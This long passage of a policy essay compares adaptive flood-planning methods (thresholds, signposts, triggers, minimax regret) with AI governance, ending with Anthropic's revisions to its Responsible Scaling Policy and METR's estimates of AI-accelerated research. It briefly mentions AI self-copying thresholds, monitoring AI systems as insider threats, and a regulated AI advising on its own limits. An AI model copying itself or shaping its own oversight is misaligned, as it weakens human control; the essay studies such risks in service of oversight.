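Many of these studies also use "pathways" in a looser sense than the Thames planners did. Sparkes, Totin and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptation pathways to inform policy and practice in the context of development*, classified twelve cases from a journal's special issue, none of which was mainly about performance thresholds. In Nepal, for example, researchers asked people what future they wanted and worked backwards to the steps needed to reach it, which gives the plan an endpoint. Only one of the twelve built in monitoring and evaluation, although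 some were literature reviews that may not have needed it. The number of pathways studies therefore overstates how much experience there is with thresholds and triggers.

### Expert scores for 61 coasts

*Status of global coastal adaptation* (Magnan, Bell and colleagues, 2023) reports how 17 experts scored 61 coastal areas from 0 to 4 on 19 questions about knowledge of the risks, planning, action, capacity, evidence of reduced risk and long-term pathways. The areas scored lowest on pathways, at about 1.5 out of 4, or 62 per cent short of the maximum.

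Haasnoot and colleagues cite this study as finding some evidence of pathways-like work in 8 of the 61 areas. Magnan and colleagues name nine areas that did well at sequencing their options, weighing trade-offs and avoiding measures that would increase risk later. Eight of the nine are in high-income regions, including London, Rotterdam, Charleston and Halifax. The ninth is southern Cuba, which Haasnoot and colleagues' count probably leaves out. The experts chose the 61 areas to illustrate different kinds of coast, so neither figure is a reliable estimate of the share worldwide.

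Magnan and colleagues also found that governments were better at writing plans than at carrying them out. About 40 per cent of the areas scored above "moderate" for designing local adaptation plans of any kind, but only 21 per cent did for implementing them. About 83 per cent scored moderate or lower on evidence that their measures had reduced the risk. These scores are expert judgements, and Haasnoot co-wrote the study, but the low scores give no sign that the experts favoured the method.

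### What Dutch participants thought

In 2013 researchers at Erasmus University Rotterdam surveyed people who had registered for the Delta Programme's congress. Of the 1,481 people invited, 645 replied (Deltaprogramma, 2014). Bloemen and colleagues report the answers most relevant to adaptive planning.

| Respondents' view | Share |
|---|---|
| The programme successfully connects short-term decisions with long-term objectives | 72% |
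| The preferred regional strategies are robust | 56% |
| The use of adaptive pathways is positive | 47% |
| Unable to judge the use of pathways | 15% |
| Worried about keeping the capacity to adapt during implementation | 43% |

Respondents were more positive about the programme's long-term thinking than about the pathways. Even among those who felt able to judge the pathways, only 55 per cent were positive. Some may have thought that the Delta Commissioner or the dedicated fund did more than the pathways to connect short-term decisions with long-term aims.

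People who register for a programme's congress are likely to work on it or support it, and 836 of those invited, more than half, did not reply. Depending on the views of those who didn't reply, the majority view, held by 72 per cent of respondents, could be held by anywhere from 31 to 88 per cent of everyone invited. The survey also took place before parliament accepted the plan in 2014, so respondents were judging how the programme planned, not what it had achieved.

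Some responsibilities would return to ministries and local governments once the strategies were complete, and 43 per cent of respondents feared that this would make the programme less able to deal with unexpected conditions during implementation. Since the respondents probably favoured the programme, this concern is more informative than their praise.

Jeroen Rijke's 2014 study surveyed the people who had drawn up the Dutch strategies. Bloemen and colleagues report that respondents rated pathways 4.6 out of 5 for helping to bring long-term objectives into short-term decisions, 4.2 for raising awareness of uncertainty, and 4.1 for helping to develop strategies that could be adjusted later. Pathways scored highest for the kind of guidance that MacAskill finds missing from protopianism.

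Although the method helped these planners think about the long term, they reported that determining thresholds and valuing flexibility were among its hardest parts. Planners need both to turn a lasting aim into decisions with dates. They often found real options analysis too complex to use. Without a value for flexibility, planners will struggle to persuade a finance ministry to pay for land that the country may never need.

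These surveys were not fully independent. The Delta Commissioner's staff commissioned Rijke's study, and Rijke later wrote about the programme with Bloemen, who worked for the commissioner. At the commissioner's request, Teisman and Van Buuren, who co-wrote the 2013 survey, also wrote a report on how to run the programme after 2014 (Delta Programme, 2014). Still, Rijke's survey asked which parts were least useful and most difficult, which suggests the staff wanted more than praise.

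*Op peil*, an official evaluation by Veld, van Vliet-Kuiper and Noordegraaf in 2016, concluded that the Delta Act and the arrangements it created had worked very well. But according to Bloemen and colleagues, the evaluators thought it was too early to judge whether adaptiveness was helping with implementation.

### Australian councils and forty other cases

In 2012 the Australian government funded an 18-month programme for coastal decision-makers to try out adaptive pathways. Lin, Capon and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptation Pathways in Coastal Case Studies*, analysed documents from completed projects and surveyed participants. Haasnoot and colleagues describe this as a survey of 13 projects, while Bloemen and colleagues say it covered eight.

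Many of the councils used the approach in their decision-making, but cautiously. They tended to emphasise existing economic, administrative and legal considerations over residents' views or new possibilities. Some involved residents in their decisions, but many kept collecting technical data to defend their policies. Lin and colleagues also found that it was often unclear who was responsible for the next steps and what legal and financial consequences those steps would have.

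This is useful evidence that ordinary councils, which have no Delta Commissioner or dedicated fund, can draw up pathways. It cannot show whether they would follow them. If the sea rises by 5 mm a year, it rises less than a centimetre in 18 months, so few councils would have reached a trigger.

Malekpour and Newig (2020), in *Putting adaptive planning into practice*, analysed 40 real applications of adaptive planning around the world and compared them with an ideal version of the approach. They found the applications "far from ideal". They also tested statistically which conditions helped or hindered implementation. They concluded that adaptive planning needs:

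- a dedicated body to coordinate the parties and broker agreements
- investment plans that extend beyond short budget cycles
- people from different disciplines who challenge each other's assumptions

They add that governments should judge success by long-term benefits instead of quick fixes.

The Dutch programme, with its commissioner and long-term fund, fits these findings well. But 40 cases are too few to detect anything except strong effects. If half of them had a coordinating body, and six of the 20 without one went well, about 14 of the 20 with one would have to go well before the difference was clearly more than chance. Governments with a coordinating body may also have been rich and committed already, so creating one elsewhere might achieve less. Following the ideal procedure closely does not guarantee better protection from floods.

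### Why some people preferred a fixed plan

The review by Haasnoot and colleagues includes feedback from people who used pathways for particular decisions. At Lakes Entrance, a small coastal town in Australia, residents who described themselves as climate sceptics accepted modest first steps, with later steps depending on changes they could see for themselves. This is some evidence that people who disagree about what will happen can still agree on a plan.

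In three Swedish municipalities, workshop participants became more confident about dealing with uncertain sea-level rise, but they used their new understanding of adaptive planning to justify fixed plans. They thought the law might not allow an adaptive plan, had little experience of such plans and did not want to prescribe actions that might be hard to enforce later.

On the Hutt River in New Zealand, planners showed that work could be spread over time, but residents asked for land to be given up to the river soon, because the money was available then and might not be later. Residents also thought it unfair to leave the people affected waiting for a decision.

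Some stakeholders in Los Angeles distrusted adaptive management because they saw it as a way to postpone hard decisions without committing anyone to act later. American courts have raised a related objection, rejecting some adaptive water plans because agencies did not specify how they would meet their legal duties.

These doubts are reasonable, and the earlier example of the upgradeable wall shows how much they can matter. When high and low climate impacts were equally likely, the upgradeable wall was worth 15 more than the standard wall, assuming a later government would pay for the upgrade if it were needed. If the first stage alone prevents no damage when impacts are high, this advantage disappears once the chance that the later government refuses exceeds one in four. Residents who distrust their future politicians may therefore be right to prefer the standard wall.

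### The missing comparison

Many of the people who have assessed adaptive pathways, including Haasnoot, Kwakkel and Lawrence, helped to develop or promote them. These three and Di Fant judged how pathways had contributed to decisions largely from their own experience and from planning documents. Their article reports disappointing cases, but in a more positive summary for PreventionWeb they wrote that the method "helps to accelerate adaptation". That claim is hard to support when so few plans have gone ahead.

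Failures are also less likely to reach the literature. Suppose 100 councils try the method and it helps 30 of them. If researchers write up half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, they publish 15 successes and seven failures. A reviewer who reads every paper would find a success rate of 68 per cent, when the true rate is 30 per cent. Nobody knows how large this bias is for adaptive planning.

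These surveys and reviews also lack a comparison group of similar places that planned conventionally. The English study of climate allowances came closer by comparing fixed with adaptive guidance, but it examined how authorities changed their plans, not how well they protected people.

*Adaptation planning in large cities is unlikely to be effective*, a 2021 article, explains that researchers can rarely judge plans by their outcomes because governments have implemented too few of the plans and nobody knows when the impacts will come. Even a large comparison would take a long time. If 50 towns each had a 1% chance of flooding in any given year, they would have about five floods in ten years. If adaptive planning halved the risk for another 50 towns, they would have two or three, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

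Researchers could learn more quickly by studying councils' planning decisions instead of floods. If a government couldn't fund every council that wanted to try adaptive pathways, it could choose among them by lottery, which would make the chosen councils and the others similar at the start. When national sea-level projections next changed, researchers could record how long each council took to revise its plans, how much the changes cost and whether the land it needed was still available.

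## What would have to hold for the methods to work for transformative AI

Nearly all the experience with these methods comes from water management. Researchers have proposed using them for AI, and a few have built mathematical models of particular choices. But no one seems to have published a study that tests AI policies against thousands of simulated futures to find out when each one fails, as RAND did for pollution and the Bureau of Reclamation did for the Colorado River.

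### What researchers have proposed and what they have modelled

A series on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Decision-making Under Deep Uncertainty* (not the climate chapter of the same name), introduces the methods to people who work on AI governance. It sketches a simulation in which AI companies, regulators and the public each follow their own rules, but reports no results. The uncertain inputs would include how fast AI improves and how many secret projects exist, and the policies would include audits and monitoring of the chip supply. A later proposal, not yet carried out, would give think tanks free software to generate tens of thousands of futures, so that they could prepare for shocks such as a blockade of Taiwan.

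In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) applies the reasoning of robust decision making to AI companies' safety policies, again without running a model. Mengesha proposes a public registry of "if-then" plans. Companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would state what they would do in each of a shared set of scenarios, and a public authority would look for gaps in the plans. An organisation that failed to act when its own "if" condition was met could lose a bond.

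RAND has published several studies of advanced AI, but these review forecasts, run exercises or use game theory. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants face a scenario that is both a national crisis and a signpost of where AI is heading. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, presents five scenarios to inform policy under deep uncertainty. A few scenarios can help officials rehearse, but they can miss the combination of events that makes a plan fail, as the three published scenarios did in RAND's pollution experiment.

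In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan comes closer to using the planners' methods. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power between building stronger AI, safety research and serving customers. Nobody knows how productive the safety research will be, so Gan uses minimax regret to choose a fixed division. Among the divisions tested, committing early loses little unless safety research also makes AI more capable.

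*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) comes nearest to a theory of slowing down as evidence arrives. In its model, a regulator caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the cap as information comes in. The company may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule has a better worst case across everything the company might know or want. The reason is that scaling up can't be undone, whereas a company that goes slowly now can still stop later if the news is bad.

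However, their regulator starts with a probability that the technology is dangerous, so the rule is robust to ignorance about the company but not about the technology. The model also has only one company, and the regulator can always see how far the company has scaled up and enforce the cap.

### Speeding up, slowing down or waiting for a trigger

MacAskill's test question was whether society should accelerate AI or slow it down. An adaptive planner would add the option of continuing at full speed while preparing a slowdown, which would begin when a signpost reached its trigger. The three plans can be compared in four imaginary futures:

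- **Safe:** AI causes no catastrophe at any speed.
- **Timely warning:** full speed leads to catastrophe, but the signpost reaches its trigger early enough to prevent it.
- **Late warning:** full speed leads to catastrophe, and the trigger comes too late.
- **Careless rival:** the leading developers would finish safely at full speed, but if they slow down, a careless rival overtakes them and causes a catastrophe.

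All the numbers in the table are illustrative. The loss is 10 for a slowdown, 2 for monitoring and preparation, and 100 for a catastrophe. Regret is in brackets after each loss.

| Plan | Safe | Timely warning | Late warning | Careless rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed up | 0 (0) | 100 (90) | 100 (90) | 0 (0) |
| Slow down now | 10 (10) | 10 (0) | 10 (0) | 110 (110) |
| Slow down on a trigger | 2 (2) | 12 (2) | 102 (92) | 2 (2) |

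If people consider only the safe and timely-warning futures, the trigger has the smallest maximum regret, at 2. If they add the late warning, the trigger's maximum rises to 92 and slowing down now is best, at 10. If they also add the careless rival, slowing down now has a maximum of 110 and speeding up becomes the best plan, at 90. Speeding up beats the trigger by only two points, although it ends in catastrophe in half the futures. Minimax regret is of little help when every plan goes very badly in at least one future. Robust satisficing with a threshold of 20 at least eliminates speeding up, which passes in two futures while the other plans each pass in three.

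Probabilities show more clearly what the choice depends on. Let t be the chance of a timely warning, l the chance of a late one and v the chance of the careless rival. The expected losses are

speed up: 100 × (t + l)

slow down now: 10 + 100 × v

slow down on a trigger: 2 + 10 × t + 100 × l.

The trigger is better than speeding up if t is above about 2.2 per cent. The chance of a late warning does not affect this comparison, because both plans fail in that future. The trigger is better than slowing down now if

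l − v < 0.08 − 0.1 × t.

If t is 20 per cent, waiting for the trigger is better unless a late warning is more than 6 percentage points more likely than a careless rival. If a catastrophe counts as a loss of 10,000 instead of 100, that margin shrinks to 0.06 points. People who disagree greatly about how bad a catastrophe would be can therefore agree that the choice between slowing down now and waiting depends on whether a late warning is more likely than a careless rival.

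This question is narrower than the original one, but still hard. A backfire is more likely if companies stockpile chips during a pause, as MacAskill fears, or if the slowdown is long. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to pause AI, assumes that a rival six months behind would catch up about 12 months into a pause. But a warning that officials ignore counts as late even if it arrives in time, so l includes political failure as well as poor measurement.

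The table also assumes that a slowdown always prevents the catastrophe, except in the careless-rival future. In practice, it would do so only if developers used the extra time to make AI safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan considers a regulator who promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling of about 1 per cent and to delay no stage of development by more than a year. Without protection, the risk from the final AI system would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety, this takes about 17 months, which fits within the 30 months allowed for all development. But if safety research is only half as productive as Gan assumes, it takes about 34 months, and no policy can keep both promises. Gan's inputs are the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, because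 nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

### Three civilizational aims as thresholds and triggers

MacAskill's societal primary goods and his conditions for steering a society include very low catastrophic risk, the ability to avoid war, and keeping many futures possible. The table is an attempt to turn each into the kind of plan a flood authority could use. The 1 per cent ceiling is the AI Futures Project's example, and the 17 months come from Gan's scenario. The other figures are hypothetical.

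| | Very low catastrophic risk | Ability to avoid war | Keeping options open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | At most a 1% risk per company each month | Rival governments can always reach each other within an hour | People can take back any vital service from AI within 30 days |
| Signpost | Outside assessors' estimates | Response times in monthly tests of the hotline | Time taken in yearly drills |
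| Trigger | The estimate is on course to pass 1% within the lead time | Two late responses in a row | Any drill takes more than 20 days |
| Lead time | About 17 months | Weeks to repair the hotline, years to negotiate a treaty | A year to retrain staff |
| Action | Move computing power from capability to safety research | Call emergency talks | Stop automating that service and train more people |

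The threshold for catastrophic risk is exact, but too high to be called "very low". A company that ran a 1 per cent risk every month for 18 months would have a 16.5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. London's standard of one in 1,000 a year is about 120 times stricter. Meeting it in Gan's scenario would require nearly 13 halvings, or about 37 months of safety research, but the scenario allows only 30.

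The signpost is a greater difficulty. To limit how companies use computing power, a regulator has to check what the chips are doing, but to enforce a risk ceiling it has to know the risk itself. The only way Gan suggests to estimate that risk is to rely on the judgement of third-party assessors. Planners on the Rhine also used an indirect signpost, low summer flows, but they had decades of records and tested models linking it to the climate. There is no comparable record linking test results to the chance of losing control of AI.

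The plan covers a small part of the aim of preventing war. Governments can test a hotline every month, and a working one might stop a misunderstanding from escalating. But two governments could answer every call promptly and still fight over Taiwan. If the plan's threshold is "no war", governments would also get no warning before they cross it.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, suggest an approach that depends less on a trigger. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can do most valuable work at least as well as people.) They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the race to AGI or slow it down. They hope an adversary would then have less to gain from an attack. Governments can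 add resilience year by year, as the Dutch add sand to their coast. But a rival might see the new defences as preparation for an attack.

The aim of keeping options open is easiest to apply to transformative AI when people name the option they want to keep. For example, a hospital that wants to be able to work without AI can test whether its staff could do so by switching the AI off for a day. The general aim of keeping options open is much harder to apply, because somebody has to decide which options count. A government that slows AI down keeps the option of stopping but may lose the option of leading. Counting would not show which policy keeps more options open, because the total depends on how finely the analyst divides them.

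### What flood planners could rely on

Flood planning worked best where six conditions held:

- the hazard followed a gradual trend
- everyone could see the signpost
- the warning came early enough for the lead time
- one authority was responsible
- the parties agreed on a standard
- the hazard did not react to the plan

The Thames plan comes closest to meeting all six conditions. Other plans ran into trouble where a condition was missing. River flows showed no clear signal for decades, Dutch fresh-water planners had no precise standard, and no single authority could bind the seven Colorado states. This pattern comes from only a few cases, but it suggests where the methods might run into trouble with AI.

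Experts disagree about whether AI will follow a gradual trend. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes three positions. Some researchers expect AI to speed up its own development slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Others expect AI systems that do AI research to make years of progress in months or weeks, perhaps inside a laboratory before outsiders notice. A third group expects limited hardware, limited data or missing ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more.

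Adaptive plans work best if AI progress is gradual. If progress is sudden, warnings are more likely to come late, which strengthens the case for acting in advance. If bottlenecks slow progress, starting a slowdown now may sacrifice a lot for little benefit.

### Six doublings in eighteen months

One recent measurement shows how quickly a trend in AI can steepen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well 20 AI models choose experiments. Each model decided what to try and what to conclude on open-ended AI research problems, while a separate AI agent wrote the code and ran the experiments. The study compared the computing time each model needed to match the best result from human experts. The best model was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts.

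Among leading models, this efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has since doubled about every three months. Suppose a safety measure takes 18 months from decision to operation. At the recent rate, AI would go through six doublings in that time and become 64 times as efficient at choosing experiments. For a quantity that grows by doubling, the trigger has to be

trigger = threshold ÷ 2^(lead time ÷ doubling time).

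The table applies this to an 18-month lead time. The range for the recent trend is Jaffe and Sherburn's 95 per cent confidence interval.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Trigger, as a share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency since December 2025, best estimate | 3.0 months | 64-fold | 1.6% |
| Efficiency since December 2025, fast end of the range | 1.7 months | about 1,500-fold | 0.06% |
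| Efficiency since December 2025, slow end of the range | 5.0 months | 12-fold | 8% |
| Efficiency before December 2025 | 14.0 months | 2.4-fold | 41% |
| Quality of the final result | 14.6 months | 2.4-fold | 43% |

A planner who set the trigger in November 2025, using the trend at the time, would have placed it at 41 per cent of the threshold. If AI reached that trigger after the trend had steepened, it would cross the threshold about four months later, 14 months before the measure was ready. The sea-defence example has the same acceleration problem, but planners there have years to respond instead of months. A trigger at 1.6 per cent of the threshold would be early enough at the recent rate, but almost any leading model might already have passed it, in which case the plan amounts to acting now.

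The 64-fold figure is an extrapolation, and there are good reasons to doubt it as a guide to danger. The recent trend covers less than a year. Each task used a single chip and gave quick, clear scores, unlike much real research. Jaffe and Sherburn looked for inventions in 540 of the models' final submissions and found none. The quality of the models' final results also showed no acceleration, so two reasonable signposts from the same experiment lead to triggers almost 30 times apart. Planners would have to choose between them without knowing which better tracks the danger.

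AI may shorten lead times too, since it can already write monitoring software, search for flaws in safeguards and draft regulations. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a stronger version of this argument, in which society prepares only for the problem of making superintelligence safe and leaves the other problems for it to solve.

The reply is partly right, but AI speeds up some steps more than others. It can help negotiators prepare, but it can't make a rival government trust an inspection. Suppose six of the 18 months are technical work and 12 are negotiation, legislation and appeals. If AI makes the technical work ten times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the lead time falls to 12.6 months, and efficiency still grows about 18-fold in that time.

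Safety research may also benefit less than capability research, because good safety results are harder to recognise. In a version of TasteVal that hid the scoring method, two models were about half as efficient, though with only four tasks this difference could be due to chance. Nobody can leave the first problem to a safe superintelligence, because a superintelligence would not be safe until that problem was solved.

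### Who sees the signpost and who acts

Anyone can read the tide gauge at Southend, which has measured the same thing since 1911. By contrast, the most informative evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is in companies' internal records, which Sarma and colleagues propose that companies share with regulators or independent evaluators. Public tests help, but leading ones often become too easy within two years, so planners may have to replace them several times while trying to follow one trend.

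AI planners also have to check their indicator more often than the Thames planners check theirs. With a three-month doubling time, it could grow 16-fold even between yearly checks.

Sarma and colleagues recommend explicit triggers for reassessing plans, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. But they warn against treating these as "trip wires" that automatically set off a particular response. AI has already passed professional examinations and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of them changed policy dramatically. Their caution is sensible, because nobody can foresee every circumstance in which AI might reach a trigger. However, if officials must first debate what a trigger means, they will take longer to respond.

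AI also has no equivalent of the Delta Commissioner. Mengesha points out that regulators, infrastructure operators, AI companies and cloud providers each control only part of the response. Companies have set their own thresholds, but these mostly cover what each company will do by itself.

Uncertainty about where danger begins makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments in which players contribute money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When they don't know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate. Each player expects the others to hold back and so sees no point in paying.

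*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) is more hopeful. It finds that conditions for cooperation can emerge when a game-theoretic model of the race to AGI includes existential risks that build up over time. The two findings are compatible if governments agree that the danger is real but disagree about how close it is. They would then want an agreement but struggle to keep it. A registry of if-then plans might help by showing each government what the others intended to do, though it would help less if the most important responses were military secrets.

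### A hazard that reacts to the plan

London can publish a trigger in its flood plan without changing how fast the sea rises. AI companies, however, may respond to a published trigger, for example by stopping just below a test score that would require new safeguards, or by postponing the test. A rival government that knows when the leader will pause can plan to catch up then.

Even forecasts can change what happens. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which may bring advanced AI sooner. They compare this to Moore's law, an observation about progress in computer chips that manufacturers turned into a shared target. A government that plans for very rapid progress could likewise encourage investors to fund it.

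Reactions can also help, because a company that expects to lose a valuable release by failing a safety test has a reason to make its AI safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo designed their speed limit for a company that reacts, and its guarantee holds however the company exploits its private knowledge. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, it is the only equally robust rule that the regulator would still want to keep later, which is an advantage over a trigger that ministers will be tempted to ignore.

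A speed limit also needs a simpler signpost, since the regulator has to measure how far a company has scaled up, not how close it is to disaster. But the limit restrains only companies within the regulator's reach. If a rival abroad is free to go faster, the careless-rival future is possible again.

### When the standard itself will change

Flood planners revise their standards too, but they can expect to keep wanting fewer floods. People aiming for a viatopia expect to change their minds about what counts as better. They might conclude that digital minds can suffer, and a plan that looked excellent by the old standard would then look terrible.

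Planners can test a plan against several sets of values, as Lempert's team did with its four measures of progress. Suppose plan P scores 9 if digital minds do not matter and 1 if they do, while plan Q scores 7 and 6. P's maximum regret, the most it can fall short of the better plan, is 5, and Q's is 2, so a cautious society would choose Q. This comparison assumes that a point means the same under both moral views, which their supporters may dispute. It also covers only views that somebody can describe today.

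A society can instead set a threshold for its ability to change course. For example, it might require that successors be able to reverse any major commitment within ten years. This is close to Simon's advice about irreversible commitments, and people with very different ideals could accept it. But waiting can also be irreversible, as when a patient dies before a delayed cure arrives.

A government about to breach its standard can also use revision as an excuse, loosening the standard and saying that it has learned something. One safeguard is to let stricter standards take effect at once but make looser ones wait a year for an independent review. This favours caution, so people who think the present standard is too strict will object, and with a three-month doubling time they could lose a great deal in a year.

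The reviewers may also ask an AI system whether the limits on AI are too tight, in which case the system they are regulating would help to set its own limits. Its advice might be excellent, but the reviewers would need a way to check it without relying on the same system.

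## How trigger-based AI commitments have worked so far

AI companies have been writing their own triggers since 2023. Their commitments take the form "if a model can do X, we will do Y", where X is a dangerous capability and Y is a safeguard or a pause until the safeguard exists. AI companies have already reached some of their triggers, while the Thames planners will wait decades to learn whether anyone acts on their largest ones.

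### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, borrowing graded safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous germs. More dangerous models required stronger safeguards, and Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind then published similar frameworks. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below them. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds.

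The first policy also allowed for lead time, as a flood authority does when it sets its trigger below the threshold. Anthropic left a sixfold buffer in effective computing power between the point where its tests should give a warning and the point of danger. It dropped the figure in 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to predict how large the buffer should be.

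The clearest success came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of protections, ASL-3, which includes filters against dangerous requests and stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic had not shown that the model could help people with basic training make biological or chemical weapons, but it could no longer rule this out, so it acted without waiting for proof that might have come too late.

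### Learning or retreat

Anthropic had issued nine versions of the policy by July 2026, five of them that year. The table sorts the main changes by whether they loosened or tightened the company's obligations.

| Version | Looser | Stricter |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and survive unaided leads to more tests, no longer automatically to stronger safeguards | New threshold for AI that speeds up AI research |
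| March 2025 | No promise to define the next level's tests in advance | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes |
| May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not withstand sophisticated insiders | |
| February 2026 | Firm promises to delay depend on what competitors do | Regular risk reports and published safety goals |
| April to July 2026 | Fully unredacted risk reports go to at least 200 employees, no longer to all regular staff | The trust that helps govern the company can demand outside review, and the company must disclose redactions |

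The largest change to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came in February 2026. Under the 2025 version, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place. The current version separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says of the recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

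Anthropic presents this as something it learned. It argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. This is the careless-rival future from the earlier comparison of three plans, and a company that takes it seriously has a real reason not to promise an unconditional halt. Some of the smaller changes also look like ordinary correction. For instance, Anthropic decided that early signs of self-copying, which it had chosen as a trigger in 2023, did not call for ASL-3 protections.

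The timing of the changes supports a less charitable reading. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days before it first applied that standard. It gave up its unconditional promise to stop nine months before it reached its threshold for AI-accelerated research, where stopping would have been most expensive. Anthropic also made some commitments stricter, but those changes mostly concern reports and reviews.

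A revision can be both well reasoned and convenient, so Anthropic's motives are hard to infer from the text. The procedure for making revisions is easier to judge. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The public may learn of a change only on the day it takes effect. If looser standards had to wait a year for independent review, the older promise would still have applied in November 2026, when Anthropic declared its threshold met. However, the older version defined that threshold differently.

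### A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic worries about this threshold because AI that improves AI could bring every other danger forward. The policy gives two ways to reach it. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has several conditions:

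- Anthropic must "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at double the rate it would expect without much help from AI, and double the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help.
- It must be plausible that automated research accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

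Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. Suppose a normal year multiplies the effective scale of AI training by g. A year at s times the normal rate then multiplies it by

g^s.

In Anthropic's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, so their combined growth, g, is 9-fold, and a year at double the rate gives 9², or 81-fold, growth. Doubling researchers' productivity would probably achieve less, because doubling effort does not necessarily double progress.

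Anthropic redefined the threshold in both April and July 2026. Under the July version, steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. The company admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### What outside evaluators could measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. It interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of the company's models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main results.

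| Estimate of the recent rate of progress | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Anthropic's index of test scores | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same index under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |

The earlier rate covers March 2024 to October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, adds that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration.

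These figures do not clearly meet the threshold. If the earlier rate is set at 1, the present rate is 2. If AI accounts for 80 per cent of that increase, the rate without AI would be 1.2, and the present rate is only 1.67 times that. On this rough calculation, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the earlier rate to be double what it would be without AI. METR's range includes that figure, but its central estimate is well below it.

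The evaluators also examined Anthropic's reports on itself. In May, METR (2026) had judged that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. The August report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version and thought the public version understated the acceleration. In Anthropic's example, the gap between 1.97 and 2 is the difference between a 76-fold and an 81-fold increase over a year, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

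METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but says they had plausibly already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking they had not.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". The reason is credible, since a description of how AI speeds up research could help a rival do the same. But the redactions mean the public has to trust METR's account of the signpost.

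Public tests are only a partial substitute. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a METR update on publicly available models, reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### How Anthropic declared the threshold met

Anthropic changed its public position within about two weeks, in the documents it filed before selling shares. In the first version, dated 26 October, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it admitted that this had already happened and said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

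The day before, Anthropic had said in a safety report that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to meet the threshold. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because one is about a single model and the other about where the company's research is heading.

Acting on expectations is sensible when waiting for a clear trend would leave too little time to prepare, as it would for peak river flows. But an expectation is harder to check than a measurement. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when, and it redacted forecasts that METR had seen.

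### What the policy required

For this threshold, Anthropic's plan is to:

- pursue ambitious research on protecting its systems from the best-resourced attackers
- log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including from staff and AI systems
- test Claude's behaviour and tendencies systematically
- become better at finding ways round its own safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them
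- publish risk reports on all this, with outside review

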